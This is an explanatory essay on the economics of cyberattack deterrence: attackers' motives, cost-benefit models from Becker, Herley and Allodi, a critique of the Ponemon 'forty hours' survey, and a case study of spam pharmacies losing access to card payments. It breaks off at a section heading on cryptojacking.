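# Attackers' motives and the costs that deter them: profit, status, curiosity and ideology

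## Attackers' motives and the costs that can be put on them

An attacker is a person who tries to make a protected system do what its owner forbids. The system may be a bank's network, the copy protection on a game, the security checks around an airliner, or an AI model meant to refuse dangerous requests. People who attack software usually need an exploit, a working method or piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse.

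Defenders can seldom make a system unbreakable, but they can make breaking it more expensive, difficult or dangerous, which leads some attackers to give up. How well this works depends a good deal on who is attacking and why. Obstacles that send a card thief elsewhere may only amuse a hobbyist, and a militant may be willing to accept many times as much expense, effort or danger.

### Four motives, and an attacker on a wage

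Profit is the easiest motive to recognise. In 1995 two Russian hackers stole $10 million from Citibank. *The Economics of Computer Hacking* (Leeson and Coyne, 2005) describes the theft as a sign that hacking had grown beyond teenage pranks. Status mattered more in the rival American gangs of the 1980s, such as the Legion of Doom and the Masters of Deception. Hackers who seek status take credit for their work under memorable pseudonyms, and becoming well known gets them into closed groups that share better information.

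Curious hackers break in to learn how things work and leave everything as they found it. In a survey of more than 200 hackers at two American conventions in 2000, 34 percent said they hacked to solve puzzles or challenges. *What Makes Them Click?* (Bachmann, 2008) describes the attack on Estonia in April 2007, which was motivated by ideology. After a statue of a Soviet soldier was removed, pro-Russian hackers used an estimated one million remote-controlled computers to flood the websites of the president, the parliament, the biggest bank and several newspapers. The campaign lasted a month.

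A state-sponsored attacker may have any of these motives or none, because a government pays for the work. In the late 1980s, members of a West German hacker group stole information from the US government and sold it to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. They were paid for each item they sold, but a government that employs hackers buys their tools, pays them through the months when nothing works, and can often keep them out of reach of foreign police.

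Real attackers do not fit neatly into these categories. CREST's *hacker mind set*, an overview from a British centre for research on security threats, reports no single hacker profile after almost 20 years of study. How common each motive appears also depends on whom or what researchers studied. *Hackers' Motivations* (Madarie, 2017) compares five earlier studies. At Black Hat, a security conference, 51 percent of 127 self-declared hackers gave fun or thrills as their main reason and 18 percent gave money. German federal police questioned 599 people about identity theft, nearly all of whom had used account details stolen by others, and 51 percent gave economic reasons. Of 462 defaced web pages, 71 percent carried boasts, taunts and similar pranks, and 18 percent carried messages about nation, religion or ethnicity.

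Hackers' accounts of their own motives are also not fully reliable. Nobody in the 2000 survey admitted to hacking for fame, though hackers and security experts elsewhere rank it among the leading motives. Leeson and Coyne add that many hackers enjoy misleading researchers.

Motives also change over a career. Bachmann questioned 124 people at a hacking convention in Washington in February 2008, and 60 percent said their motives had changed since they began. The share driven mainly by intellectual curiosity had fallen from 60 percent to 30 percent, while the share driven mainly by money had risen from zero to 23 percent. Respondents were recalling their early motives from memory, often after a decade, and many at the convention were security professionals, so some of the money may have been earned legally. The shift does fit the history given by Moore, Clayton and Anderson, in which amateurs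 seeking bragging rights caused much of the trouble online until about 2004, when online crime took off as an industry. Some attackers moved into security work instead, such as John Draper, who became famous in the 1970s for tricking the telephone network into giving free calls and later ran a computer security firm.

### What an attack can cost

The most obvious cost to attackers is money. In *Crime Pays If You Are Just an Average Hacker*, Shim, Allodi and Massacci watched black markets for more than six months and found exploit kits, which are ready-made packages of exploits, on offer for $1,500 to $2,500 a year. An attacker who cannot buy a kit may be able to write one, which takes time and skill instead. Attackers also risk putting in hours of work and gaining nothing. Fraudsters bear a further cost each time they approach someone who never becomes a victim, as the computer scientist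 Cormac Herley has observed.

Attackers who are detected risk arrest and prison, and sometimes lose standing among their peers. What damages their standing depends on the group. A seller whose exploit kit stops working loses his reputation with customers, while fame-driven hackers look down on anyone who takes a company's money and call such people "Microserfs". Political consequences fall mostly on governments and movements. After the attacks on Estonia, NATO sent a team of specialists, and Estonia's defence minister asked the European Union to classify the campaign as terrorism. Any government behind such a campaign would have to take such responses into account, whereas a teenager defacing web pages can ignore them.

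### The decision rule

The standard account of how these costs affect a decision comes from economics. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders can have the same desires as other people but face different benefits and costs. Becker also counted the income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", so it can include thrills and applause as well as cash.

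Hui and Zhou (2020), in *The Economics of Hacking*, applied the rule to hackers. Their hacker averages the value of getting away with the attack and the value of getting caught, weighting each by its probability, and attacks if the average beats abstaining. Splitting those values into their parts gives a form that suits every attacker discussed here. A person attacks if

p·V + E − C − r·S > A

Here p is the chance of success and V the value of success. E is the enjoyment or status gained from trying, whether or not the attempt works. C is the money and time spent, r the chance of punishment and S its severity, including disgrace and political consequences. A is the value of the next best option, which might be an honest job, an easier target or leisure.

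For a profit-seeker, E is close to zero, and the left-hand side is what the attack earns minus what it costs. Because V is a sum of money and there are usually other ways to make money, a modest change in p, V or C can change the decision. Curiosity works mainly through E. A hobbyist who fails has still enjoyed the attempt, so a lower p does little to deter them, while tedium or a better puzzle elsewhere can do a lot. For the militant, V is so large that C matters little, and the decision depends mostly on p. Prison may deter a militant less than it deters a thief, and scholars dispute how far terrorists weigh costs at all. For a state, the rule applies both to an employee, who compares wages, and to the government, for which S is mainly political.

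Status is harder to account for, because the audience sets V. In Leeson and Coyne's small model, fame takes the place of price. Hackers supply more attacks when they expect more fame, and their community gives more fame when there are more attacks to cheer, so both curves slope upward. A heavier penalty makes hackers want more fame for any given amount of hacking. If the fame they want rises faster with the amount of hacking than the fame they get, the curves then cross at a lower level of hacking than before. If the fame they get rises faster, the curves cross at a higher level, and stiffer penalties go with more attacks.

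Leeson and Coyne think this perverse case unlikely, since each further attack takes more effort while applause takes almost none. It is also doubtful because hackers would move away from the higher crossing. At the old level of hacking, the heavier penalty leaves them with less fame than they now want, so they cut back. In the perverse case, their fame then falls faster than the amount they want, so they cut back again. A defence could more plausibly backfire by making attacks harder, because harder attacks bring more notoriety. If so, V can rise along with C.

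### Forty more hours

Suppose four people want to break the protection on the same commercial program. A fraudster wants to sell illegal copies. A cracker, someone who removes copy protection, wants to release the program before rival groups do. A hobbyist wants to see how the protection works, and a militant wants to sabotage the company that makes the program. The job takes 20 hours and succeeds half the time.

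All the figures below are invented and in dollars. Applause, pleasure and devotion to a cause count as the sum each person would accept instead. An hour is worth $30 to the fraudster and $10 to each of the others. The figure for the next best option already has the value of the time it takes subtracted, so no hour is counted twice.

| Attacker | p·V | E | C | r·S | Net gain now | Next best option | Net gain with 40 more hours | Net gain with half the chance of success |
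|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | 1,500 | 0 | 600 | 400 | 500 | 300 | −700 | −250 |
| Cracker | 500 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 250 |
| Hobbyist | 50 | 400 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 100 | −200 | 175 |
| Militant | 25,000 | 500 | 200 | 10,000 | 15,300 | 5,000 | 14,900 | 2,800 |

At first all four attack, because each has a higher net gain from attacking than from the next best option. If the attack takes forty more hours, the fraudster's costs rise by $1,200 and each of the others' by $400. The fraudster, the hobbyist and the cracker then quit, but the militant continues. About seven extra hours are enough to stop the fraudster, ten to stop the hobbyist and thirty to stop the cracker, but stopping the militant would take more than a thousand.

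The cracker's result depends on the assumption that the release earns the same applause as before. If the tougher protection doubles the applause, p·V rises to $1,000, the net gain is $600 and the cracker stays. The hobbyist might stay too if the added hours were absorbing instead of dull, because E would grow along with C.

If the job again takes 20 hours but the chance of success is halved, the fraudster and the militant now drop the attack, while the cracker and the hobbyist carry on. The militant switches to another tactic worth $5,000, which has become more attractive than this one.

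Shim and colleagues ran a fuller version of this exercise on hackers who can either sell exploit kits to criminals or do lawful security work. They compared a hacker who values the lawful rewards more with one who values the criminal rewards more. Better detection could turn the first towards lawful work, but only if the detection rate was above 50 percent, and they considered 10 percent realistic. Only reducing the rewards of crime worked on both. Their inputs were partly guesses too, so the thresholds are not very reliable. The difference between the two types is more useful, because most deterrents fail once a person values the criminal reward somewhat more than the lawful one, even if their motive is less extreme than the militant's.

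### Why attacks stop

A defender who adds the forty hours and then counts fewer attacks does not yet know what happened. Deterrence by denial means dissuading an attacker by making success less likely or more expensive, which affects p and C. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of a later penalty, which affects r and S. Hui and Zhou make the same distinction between precautions defenders take beforehand and punishment governments impose later.

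Punishment does little to deter hackers, partly because they so rarely face it. In 2014 the head of the FBI's cyber division estimated that victims reported only about 10 percent of security incidents. Heavier sentences may not make up for the low chance of punishment. The term r·S is $1,000 for both a 10 percent chance of a $10,000 penalty and a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 penalty. But as Becker showed, people who dislike risk will mind the second more, and people who enjoy it will mind it less. He cites studies of seven felonies, which found that a higher chance of conviction usually reduced offences more than harsher punishment did. This implies that offenders on balance enjoy risk.

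*Cybercrime and Punishment* adds an active victim to Becker's model and assumes that a successful attack leaves too little evidence for a conviction, so only failed attacks are punished. Extra effort therefore makes an attacker more likely to win the prize and less likely to be punished. A harsher penalty makes that effort more worthwhile, so attackers work harder and succeed more often.

Attackers' beliefs about r and S matter more than the true values. *Crime and Calculation* (Botchkovar, Antonaccio and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 active users of the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' identities. Those who had more peers in the trade and were more immersed in its culture tended to see less risk and more reward. In Bachmann's survey, 45 percent of respondents had at some point considered giving up hacking. Of the whole sample, 22 percent named the general risk as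 a reason, 17 percent prosecution and 9 percent the effort. But most of those who had considered quitting were still hacking when he asked.

Incapacity means that an attacker still wants to attack but lacks the means or skill. Examples are a militant who would gladly spend the forty hours but cannot write the code, and a hacker in prison. The militant may return as soon as someone publishes a tool that does the hard part, whereas a deterred fraudster returns only if fraud becomes worthwhile again.

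Displacement is a shift to another target, method, place or time when one becomes harder, and hackers can easily change place. Hui and Zhou cite research that found little sign that national laws deter attacks within a country, and some sign that American law led hackers to launch their attacks from abroad. Cooperation between countries worked better. Under the Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty, attacks that flood a website with traffic fell by at least 11.8 percent, with no similar fall in countries that had opted out of the duty to help one another. This suggests that a refuge abroad had been keeping r low. However, a fall in the participating countries doesn't show how many attacks moved elsewhere.

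## The point at which an attack stops paying

Most internet users ignore most security advice, yet few of them suffer regular harm. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, finds this hard to reconcile with the usual view that a defender must block every possible attack. Even if there were two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers, the two billion people then online would have outnumbered them a thousand to one. Attackers who want money have to choose among targets, and many technically possible attacks never happen because they would lose money.

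Herley's condition for a financially motivated attack is that the average gain, counting failed attacks as well as successful ones, exceeds the cost. The decision rule in the previous section reduces to the same condition, p·V > C, when enjoyment, punishment and the next best option are left out. The gain from any victim is limited, and every attack costs something. Herley argues that if spam cost nothing to send, it would overwhelm all other traffic.

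An attacker who wants profit must find a victim, break in and turn the access into money, and the last step is often harder than the break-in. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. A thief with a stolen password therefore needs a money mule, someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a way the bank cannot reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. An attacker who wants recognition avoids the cost of turning access into money, because a few screenshots or a defaced web page are enough.

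### Costs that grow with each victim

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. Spam, viruses and mass emails that trick people into giving up passwords are all scalable. They reach nearly everyone, but they are conspicuous, so they alert defenders and attract competitors.

Most kinds of attack are non-scalable, meaning that the effort required rises in proportion to the number of victims. Guessing a password from the name of someone's dog takes research on that person, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder requires getting close to them. These attackers need an easy way to pick out the people who are worth the effort.

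The Nigerian email scam starts as a scalable attack and turns into a non-scalable one. Sending a million people the story of a hidden fortune costs almost nothing. Once someone replies, the scammer has to spend hours persuading that person to send money.

### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats the scammer as a classifier who tries to separate viable people, meaning those who will eventually pay, from everyone else. The scammer cannot see who is viable, but can rank people by visible signs and attack everyone above a cut-off. A person who takes up the scammer's time and then backs out is a false positive. Lowering the cut-off catches more viable people but also more false positives, and beyond some point the extra false positives cost more than the extra victims bring in.

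Let d be the density of viable people (their share of the population), V the amount each victim yields, and C the cost of an attempt. A scammer who cannot tell who is viable breaks even when d·V = C. If 1 percent of people are viable, each victim has to yield 100 times the cost of an attempt, or 99 times after subtracting the cost of the attempt on that victim.

Being able to rank people helps a scammer less as victims become rarer. In Herley's example, a scammer given one viable and one non-viable person ranks them correctly 90 percent of the time, and the net gain from a victim is nine times the cost of an attempt. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable cut-off selects 81.8 percent of viable people and 18.2 percent of the others. If only one in a hundred is viable, the scammer has to be more selective, and the best cut-off selects 34 percent of viable people and 1.3 percent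 of the others. The tenfold drop in density therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold.

Scammers could recover some of the profit by ranking people more accurately, but they learn to do that by finding victims. Herley thinks they might need hundreds of past victims to reach 99 percent accuracy, and a scammer who is bad at finding rare victims cannot collect that many. Even at that accuracy, if one person in 100,000 is viable and the net gain is 20 times the cost, scammers can profitably attack only 32 percent of viable people.

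Herley argues that an absurd email helps scammers sort likely victims from everyone else. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 percent mentioned other West African countries. People who recognize the story or look it up delete the email, so the scammer spends no further effort on them. A more believable email would bring more replies and more victims, but less profit.

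This explanation of the wording is less certain than the arithmetic. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on success rates. Poorly funded newcomers may be copying a cheap format that used to work, and a smaller number of plausible emails may make most of the money. The arithmetic would hold either way, because it requires only that correspondence takes time and that most people never pay.

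### One more dollar per person

As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people reply to a scam. Corresponding with each person costs the scammer $20, and each viable person yields $2,020. The scammer can pick out 10,000 promising people, of whom 5 percent are viable. Of the other 90,000, 1 percent are viable, but the scammer can't tell which.

| Group | People | Viable people | Expected takings per person | Profit per person at a cost of $20 | Profit per person at a cost of $21 |
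|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 10,000 | 500 | $101.00 | $81.00 | $80.00 |
| Others | 90,000 | 900 | $20.20 | $0.20 | −$0.80 |

Raising the cost per person by a dollar, or 5 percent, makes the larger group unprofitable. The scammer drops 90 percent of the targets, so 900 of the 1,400 viable ones escape. But total profit falls only from $828,000 to $800,000, so the scammer stays in business and the 500 easiest victims are no safer.

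The fall is this steep because attacking the larger group was barely profitable to begin with. When prospects range gradually from good to bad, as in Herley's example with one viable person in a hundred, the effect is milder. Doubling the cost relative to the net gain cuts the share of viable people attacked from 34 percent to about 21 percent. Herley also suggests giving attackers more false positives, plausible targets who will never pay. Volunteers known as scam-baiters already do this by hand, luring scammers into long, pointless conversations.

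### Old exploits that still work

Attackers economise on tools as well as on targets. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) observe in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that a new exploit is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to maintain. It loses value as people install patches that fix the flaw. If they patch at a constant rate λ, the number of vulnerable machines after time t is e^(−λt) times the original number. A new exploit adds income only from machines the old one can no longer reach or never could. Attackers therefore do best to wait until the old exploit earns so little that the extra income from a new one justifies the cost of developing it.

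The model implies that attackers will seldom develop a second exploit for the same version of a program, because it would give them access to few additional machines, and that they will leave long gaps between new exploits. Allodi and colleagues checked this against records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers and up to three years of attacks. They paired successive attacks on similar machines and compared the flaws used. The second attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. When attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent still used the same exploit. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit lasted two years before attackers replaced it.

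One apparent exception supports the idea that cost deters attackers. Attackers used two different flaws in version 7 of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, even though the model predicts that one would have been enough. The published code for the second exploit was a rearranged copy of the first, so it took almost no work to produce.

Allodi and colleagues collected their data in July 2013, and their equations account for only about 10 percent of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The delays might also occur because very few people can write reliable exploits, rather than because attackers choose to wait. Allodi and colleagues doubt this, because many sellers compete in underground markets. In their model, the reward can be money or something else, such as admiration on a hacker forum. The model covers people who attack in bulk, but not specialised groups that pursue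 a few valuable targets.

### Forty hours and $28,744

Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, funded a much-quoted survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, on when attackers give up. According to CIO's article *Survey*, 13 percent of attackers quit after a delay of five hours, 24 percent after ten, 36 percent after twenty and 60 percent after forty. The average attacker earned $28,744 a year, about a quarter of a security professional's salary.

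The respondents were 304 "threat experts" in the United States, Britain and Germany. According to Ponemon's *Flipping the economics of hacker attacks*, the institute recruited them through its own activities and security conferences. It is unclear how many were attackers. Ponemon describes 79 percent as involved in the "threat community" and the other 21 percent as very involved, whereas Palo Alto Networks' *Survey Highlights the Economics Behind Cyberattacks* (2016) mentions only the 79 percent. In *Flipping the Economy of a Hacker*, Nir, one of the people behind the study, says many participants had conducted attacks, which implies that some had not. Loeb (2016) nevertheless calls the whole panel "the bad guys".

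The 60 percent is therefore an estimate by people who know about attacks, some from experience, and not a count of real attackers who left when delayed. The panel may also have missed the most capable attackers. In Dark Reading's *Cybercrime Doesn't Pay As Much As You'd Think*, Tom Kellermann of the security company Trend Micro objects that hackers in Russia, Brazil and China seem to be absent from it.

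The earnings figure seems to be calculated from averages. CIO reports eight attacks a year, of which 42 percent succeed, and says 59 percent of the successes bring in money. That makes about two paying attacks a year, which at just under $15,000 each come to roughly $29,000. Comparing that with a professional's salary is also misleading, because Loeb gives the attacker's working year as 705 hours, about a third of a full-time job. Per hour, attackers earned 38.8 percent less than security professionals, a much smaller gap than the one in annual pay.

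Even the hours seem partly assumed. According to Rippleshot's *Unpacking the Economics of Data Breaches*, a blog post from a fraud-detection company, Ponemon assumed that 80 percent of attacks faced typical defences and 20 percent faced excellent ones. At the survey's averages of 70 hours for typical defences and 147 for excellent ones, eight attacks in that mix would take about 683 hours in total.

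What the 60 percent do next matters even more than their number. Ponemon says they move on to another target, which displaces attacks rather than preventing them. Palo Alto Networks says the delay can "eliminate" as much as 60 percent of attacks, and then recommends the kind of products it sells. The survey cannot show what would happen if every company added forty hours and attackers had no easier target left.

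### Attacks that go ahead anyway

The break-even condition gives little protection to a very valuable target. If V is large enough, an attack can be profitable even after months of preparation and many failures, and Herley accepts that the owner of an infinitely valuable asset could not safely neglect any defence. A large prize is still out of reach for many people without savings. Herley imagines an attacker who has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Even if each victim yields a thousand times the cost of an attempt, this attacker has about a 60 percent chance of running out of money before finding one, whereas a government or an established gang can keep paying for attempts.

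Attackers also act on what they believe they will earn, and they may be badly wrong. Herley describes a scammer who thinks victims are ten times as common and five times as lucrative as they are, and who claims 99 percent accuracy in ranking people when the true figure is 90. The return is almost 7,000 times smaller than expected. Such losses should eventually drive the scammer out, but only after people have been harmed, and popular stories of easy billions may attract replacements.

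An attack that looks unprofitable can be worthwhile for someone whose other work would pay little. Scott Simkin of Palo Alto Networks told CIO that the survey's average earnings were not much money "in the more established countries". They could be a good income elsewhere. The forty extra hours that cost the fraudster in the previous section $1,200 would cost someone who could otherwise earn $2 an hour only $80.

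Automation weakens the argument most where labour is the main cost. If software reduced the cost of corresponding with each person in the invented scam from $20 to $2, the scammer could break even with one viable person in a thousand instead of one in a hundred. As the cost approaches zero, false positives stop mattering and a believable email becomes more profitable than an absurd one. Similarly, in Allodi and colleagues' model, an attacker who can develop exploits for nothing has no reason to wait. Language models can now write persuasive letters and help to write exploits, so defenders can rely less on the tedium of either task to deter attackers. Cashing out should remain harder to automate, because a bank can reverse a transfer however cheaply the thief obtained the password.

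## Spam pharmacies and the loss of their banks

Cashing out was also the weak point of the spam trade. In June 2010 Symantec estimated that 80 percent of spam advertised drugs sold without a prescription. To earn anything, the sellers had to take card payments from strangers, which required a bank. From 2011 drug and software companies began to target the sellers' banking, and researchers who were already buying from the same websites recorded what happened.

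### From an email to an envelope of pills

Most spammers were affiliates, independent advertisers who earned a commission of 30 to 40 percent on each pill sale they brought in. An affiliate programme designed the website, took the payment, dealt with customers and had a supplier, usually in India, post the drugs.

McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied records of more than $185 million in sales in *PharmaLeaks* (2012). The records had leaked from three of these programmes during a feud between their owners. Programmes paid affiliates only for advertising that produced sales, and left the crime of hijacking computers to them. Affiliates could switch to a rival programme at any time, and the top tenth of them brought in 75 to 90 percent of the revenue, so a programme that could not reliably take payments risked losing most of its business.

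One sale could involve half a dozen countries. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed an email that a network of hijacked computers sent on 27 October 2010. Its link used a domain name registered in Russia and led to a shop hosted on a computer in Brazil. The payment page ran from Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the order arrived from Chennai, India.

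A programme passed each customer's card number to its own bank, which asked the customer's bank to approve the payment through the Visa or Mastercard network. If the customer disputed the charge and the seller had vanished, the seller's bank had to cover the loss, so banks charged for that risk. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) put the processing fee at under 2 percent of sales for some ordinary shops and at 10 percent or more for some high-risk sellers. High-risk sellers also had to accept a holdback, commonly a tenth of their revenue, which the processor kept for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines.

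### Three banks behind most of the spam

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which part of this business would be hardest to replace. Between August and October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam and visited the sites with automated browsers. They sorted the shops that sold drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software into 45 programmes and brands, then tried to buy from the major ones. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorised, 56 reached final payment and 49 arrived.

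The authorised payments went to 13 banks, three of which served the programmes behind more than 95 percent of the spam. That percentage measures advertising, so the three banks' share of sales could have been different. It is also based on the assumption that all of a programme's websites used the same bank, but the test purchases turned up only two exceptions.

Spammers relied on a few firms for other services too. A single Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domain names. But a new domain could cost less than a dollar and take minutes to set up, and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. Opening a bank account took days or weeks because the seller had to satisfy the bank, a payment processor and the card network, and few banks would knowingly accept such a customer. Even sellers who used a middleman's account had to wait at least five days.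 Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four more months, and although many programmes changed banks in that time, the researchers found only one bank they had not already seen.

### What a lost holdback does to profit

A programme that lost its bank could also lose the holdback. The effect of that loss depended on the programme's profit margin, which *PharmaLeaks* reports for one programme, RX-Promotion, over seven months of 2010. For every $100 in sales, RX-Promotion made a profit of $16.30 after spending $38.10 on commissions, $17.60 on drugs and postage, $13.20 on card processing and $14.70 on everything else, including staff, servers and fines.

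If the bank keeps the $10 it held back, profit falls 61 percent, to $6.30. The whole $10 comes out of profit because the programme has already paid the affiliate and posted the pills. The programme also loses the money all at once. RX-Promotion sold $7.8 million of drugs in those seven months, so a single bank holding back 10 percent for 180 days would have held about $660,000 of the programme's money at any time, or roughly three and a half months' profit.

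This calculation assumes that the $16.30 includes money the bank had not yet released. Some programmes may have already allowed for the loss, because the operators of GlavMed and SpamIt, the other two programmes in the leak, routinely assumed that they might never receive their holdbacks. Losing the ability to process cards for controlled drugs also hurt RX-Promotion. Its revenue fell, it paid large fines, and it made a loss in at least one month, compared with a margin above 30 percent in its best month.

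### Complaints to Visa

Visa and Mastercard forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the customer's country. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, required banks that opened new accounts for high-risk online sellers to have $100 million in equity capital, and increased its fines. Around the same time, the card networks made it easier for companies to complain about counterfeits. A drug or software company could buy something from a suspect site for a few tens of dollars and report the purchase. The card network then traced the seller's bank and told it to act or face escalating fines. KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a news site about cybercrime, quoted a pharmacy programme's manager as saying that Visa's fines reached $25,000 for each domain that used brand names such as Viagra.

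McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 programmes over two years: 25 pharmacies and 15 sellers of counterfeit software. They attempted 676 orders, 429 of which succeeded, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. They identified each merchant account by its descriptor, the short text on a customer's card statement. In all but a few cases, an account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

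They then looked at what happened to their next purchase from a programme after one of its descriptors went out of use. Of these descriptors, 48 had drawn complaints and 185 had not.

| Descriptors that went out of use | Number | Next purchase through the same bank | Next purchase through a new bank | No further purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
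| Pharmacies, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| All, no complaint | 185 | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| All, complaint | 48 | 10% | 69% | 21% |

Complaints usually went with a change of bank, which took time and probably lost the programme its holdback. They made much less difference to whether the programme could still take payments. No further purchase succeeded in 10 of the 48 cases with a complaint, compared with about nine expected at the rate for cases without one. Pharmacies did slightly better after a complaint than without one. For software, the failure rate doubled, but that is based on six failures in 16 cases.

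Brand owners chose their targets, so the complaints were not randomly assigned, and some programmes appear in the data several times. Events other than the complaints also affected the banks. In November 2011, just as the software complaints began, a Latvian bank that served several software programmes was caught up in a banking crisis. Some failed purchases may only mean that a programme had learned to recognise the researchers. All the orders used Visa cards, so the results may not hold for Mastercard.

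### Why the software sellers closed

The stronger evidence on software comes from the sellers. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A member of a Russian-language forum announced that the business was coming to an end, and a week later wrote that every such programme had closed. That was an exaggeration, since some sellers were still trying to take payments months later, but *Priceless* also describes the trade as decimated.

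One large software company had caused most of the damage by complaining about all the programmes, and complaining again whenever one of them found a new account. Any bank that took on a software seller could expect trouble almost immediately, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept one. The campaign worked largely by deterring the banks, which had legitimate business to protect and could ultimately lose the right to handle card payments.

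Two programmes kept their banks by dropping that company's products. They carried on selling pirated copies of other companies' software, because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it. The other companies could have complained too, but nobody had organised them.

The pharmacies faced less thorough complaints, and their business was larger, more sophisticated and more profitable. PharmCash, a medium-sized programme, had one bank account in Mauritius and another in Georgia when complaints arrived in November 2011. Both accounts disappeared within two months, and PharmCash opened a new one at each bank. After a second round of complaints, it moved to two banks in China.

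### What it cost to stay open

Pharmacies that stayed in business tried to keep out the test buyers. Fourteen programmes telephoned customers to confirm orders, usually only for a customer's first purchase. In January 2012 RxPayouts began asking new customers for a copy of their photo ID. One affiliate complained that sales to new customers had dropped to zero, and another said that customers were completing only about 10 percent of orders. The checks also caught people paying with stolen cards, but they put off many genuine buyers. Other programmes accepted orders only from existing customers. Repeat orders can make up 30 percent of a pharmacy's sales, so this could mean giving up the other 70 percent.

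Sellers also responded by lying to the card network. Each card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 nearly 90 percent of the pharmacy payments had the right one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, sellers began posing as cosmetics shops or grocers. By the last two months of the study, almost 70 percent of the payments were miscoded. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Miscoding hid the sale but made the accounts easier to shut down, because it breaks the network's rules whatever the product is. Many banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

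Some pharmacies stopped using the name Viagra and sold the drug under its generic name, sildenafil citrate. This removed the trademark, which was the clearest grounds for a complaint, but it was also the name customers were searching for. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues had observed this for only two months when they finished, too short a time to tell whether it would protect the accounts.

Programmes that could no longer accept cards tried bank transfers, Western Union, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, wrote in the comments under the KrebsOnSecurity article that sales then fell by an order of magnitude, because most American customers would not use unfamiliar ways to pay. He said the exception was people desperate for a particular drug, such as oxycodone.

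Savage also wrote that processing fees on new pharmacy accounts had roughly doubled. At RX-Promotion's 2010 costs, doubling the fee would have cut the profit on $100 of sales from $16.30 to $3.10, and losing the holdback as well would have turned it into a loss of $6.90. By the break-even condition in the previous section, a programme in that position should close unless it can cut other costs. Savage expected programmes to try cutting commissions, since affiliates would have to accept less if every programme was in the same trouble. RxPayouts and another programme, CashAdmin, did not last that long, and he wrote that both had basically shut down by October 2012.

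### The trade since 2012

The card networks continued to tighten their rules. LegitScript's *2017 Visa Rules FactSheet* (2017), a leaflet from a company that sells compliance services, told banks and payment firms that Visa now required pharmacy merchants to be certified. According to NABP, the association of American pharmacy regulators, Mastercard also requires independent verification of anyone who sells prescription drugs online. NABP runs one of the approved verification schemes.

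KrebsOnSecurity (2020) found that the old programmes PharmCash, EvaPharmacy, Rx-Partners and Mailien were still in business in April 2020, more than eight years after the complaints began. They were benefiting from the pandemic, with hydroxychloroquine, an unproven treatment for COVID-19, accounting for as much as 25 to 30 percent of the past month's sales at some of the top programmes. A shortage interrupted those sales when India banned exports of the drug and began closing its main ports, and the programmes had to look for suppliers elsewhere. NABP found that most of the illegal pharmacies offering COVID-19 treatments still relied on affiliates to bring in customers and a central operator to handle the payments.

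More recent sites may not be selling drugs at all. In *The Dark Prescription*, Chlumecký and Bever (2025) linked at least 5,000 pharmacy domains to what they believe is a single group. The group advertises through spam and through hacked websites that rank highly in search results, and sends customers to about 60 payment domains that it controls. Chlumecký and Bever completed no purchases, so they could not tell whether the group delivers anything or simply steals card details. The shops still ask for cards but offer 10 percent off for paying in cryptocurrency. If they do sell drugs, the discount may mean card payments are still expensive for them.

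None of these accounts gives total sales before and after 2011, so it is unclear how much the complaints reduced the trade. The trade continues, and some products now sold are more dangerous than fake Viagra. Euronews' *Counterfeit medicine trade* (2026) reports that websites across Europe are selling synthetic opioids disguised as ordinary painkillers, and links counterfeit medicines to several deaths in the Netherlands.

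## Ransomware, cryptojacking and card fraud when returns fell

Most software spammers shut down when they lost their banks, while many pharmacies absorbed the higher costs and stayed in business. When an attack stops paying well enough, a profit-driven attacker either takes up honest work or moves to another crime.

What attackers do when returns fall depends on whether another attack uses similar skills and leaves more profit than both the old attack and lawful work. Suppose a card counterfeiter clears $500 a week until a new security feature cuts that to $100. Lawful work would pay $200 and online fraud $300, so the counterfeiter moves online. If online fraud also required hiring a specialist for $150 a week, it would clear only $150, and the counterfeiter would take the lawful job.

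Returns have fallen sharply in at least three criminal markets, with different results. Because the figures for these markets don't track individual criminals, they can show that one crime fell while another rose, but not whether the same people committed both.

### Mining in other people's browsers

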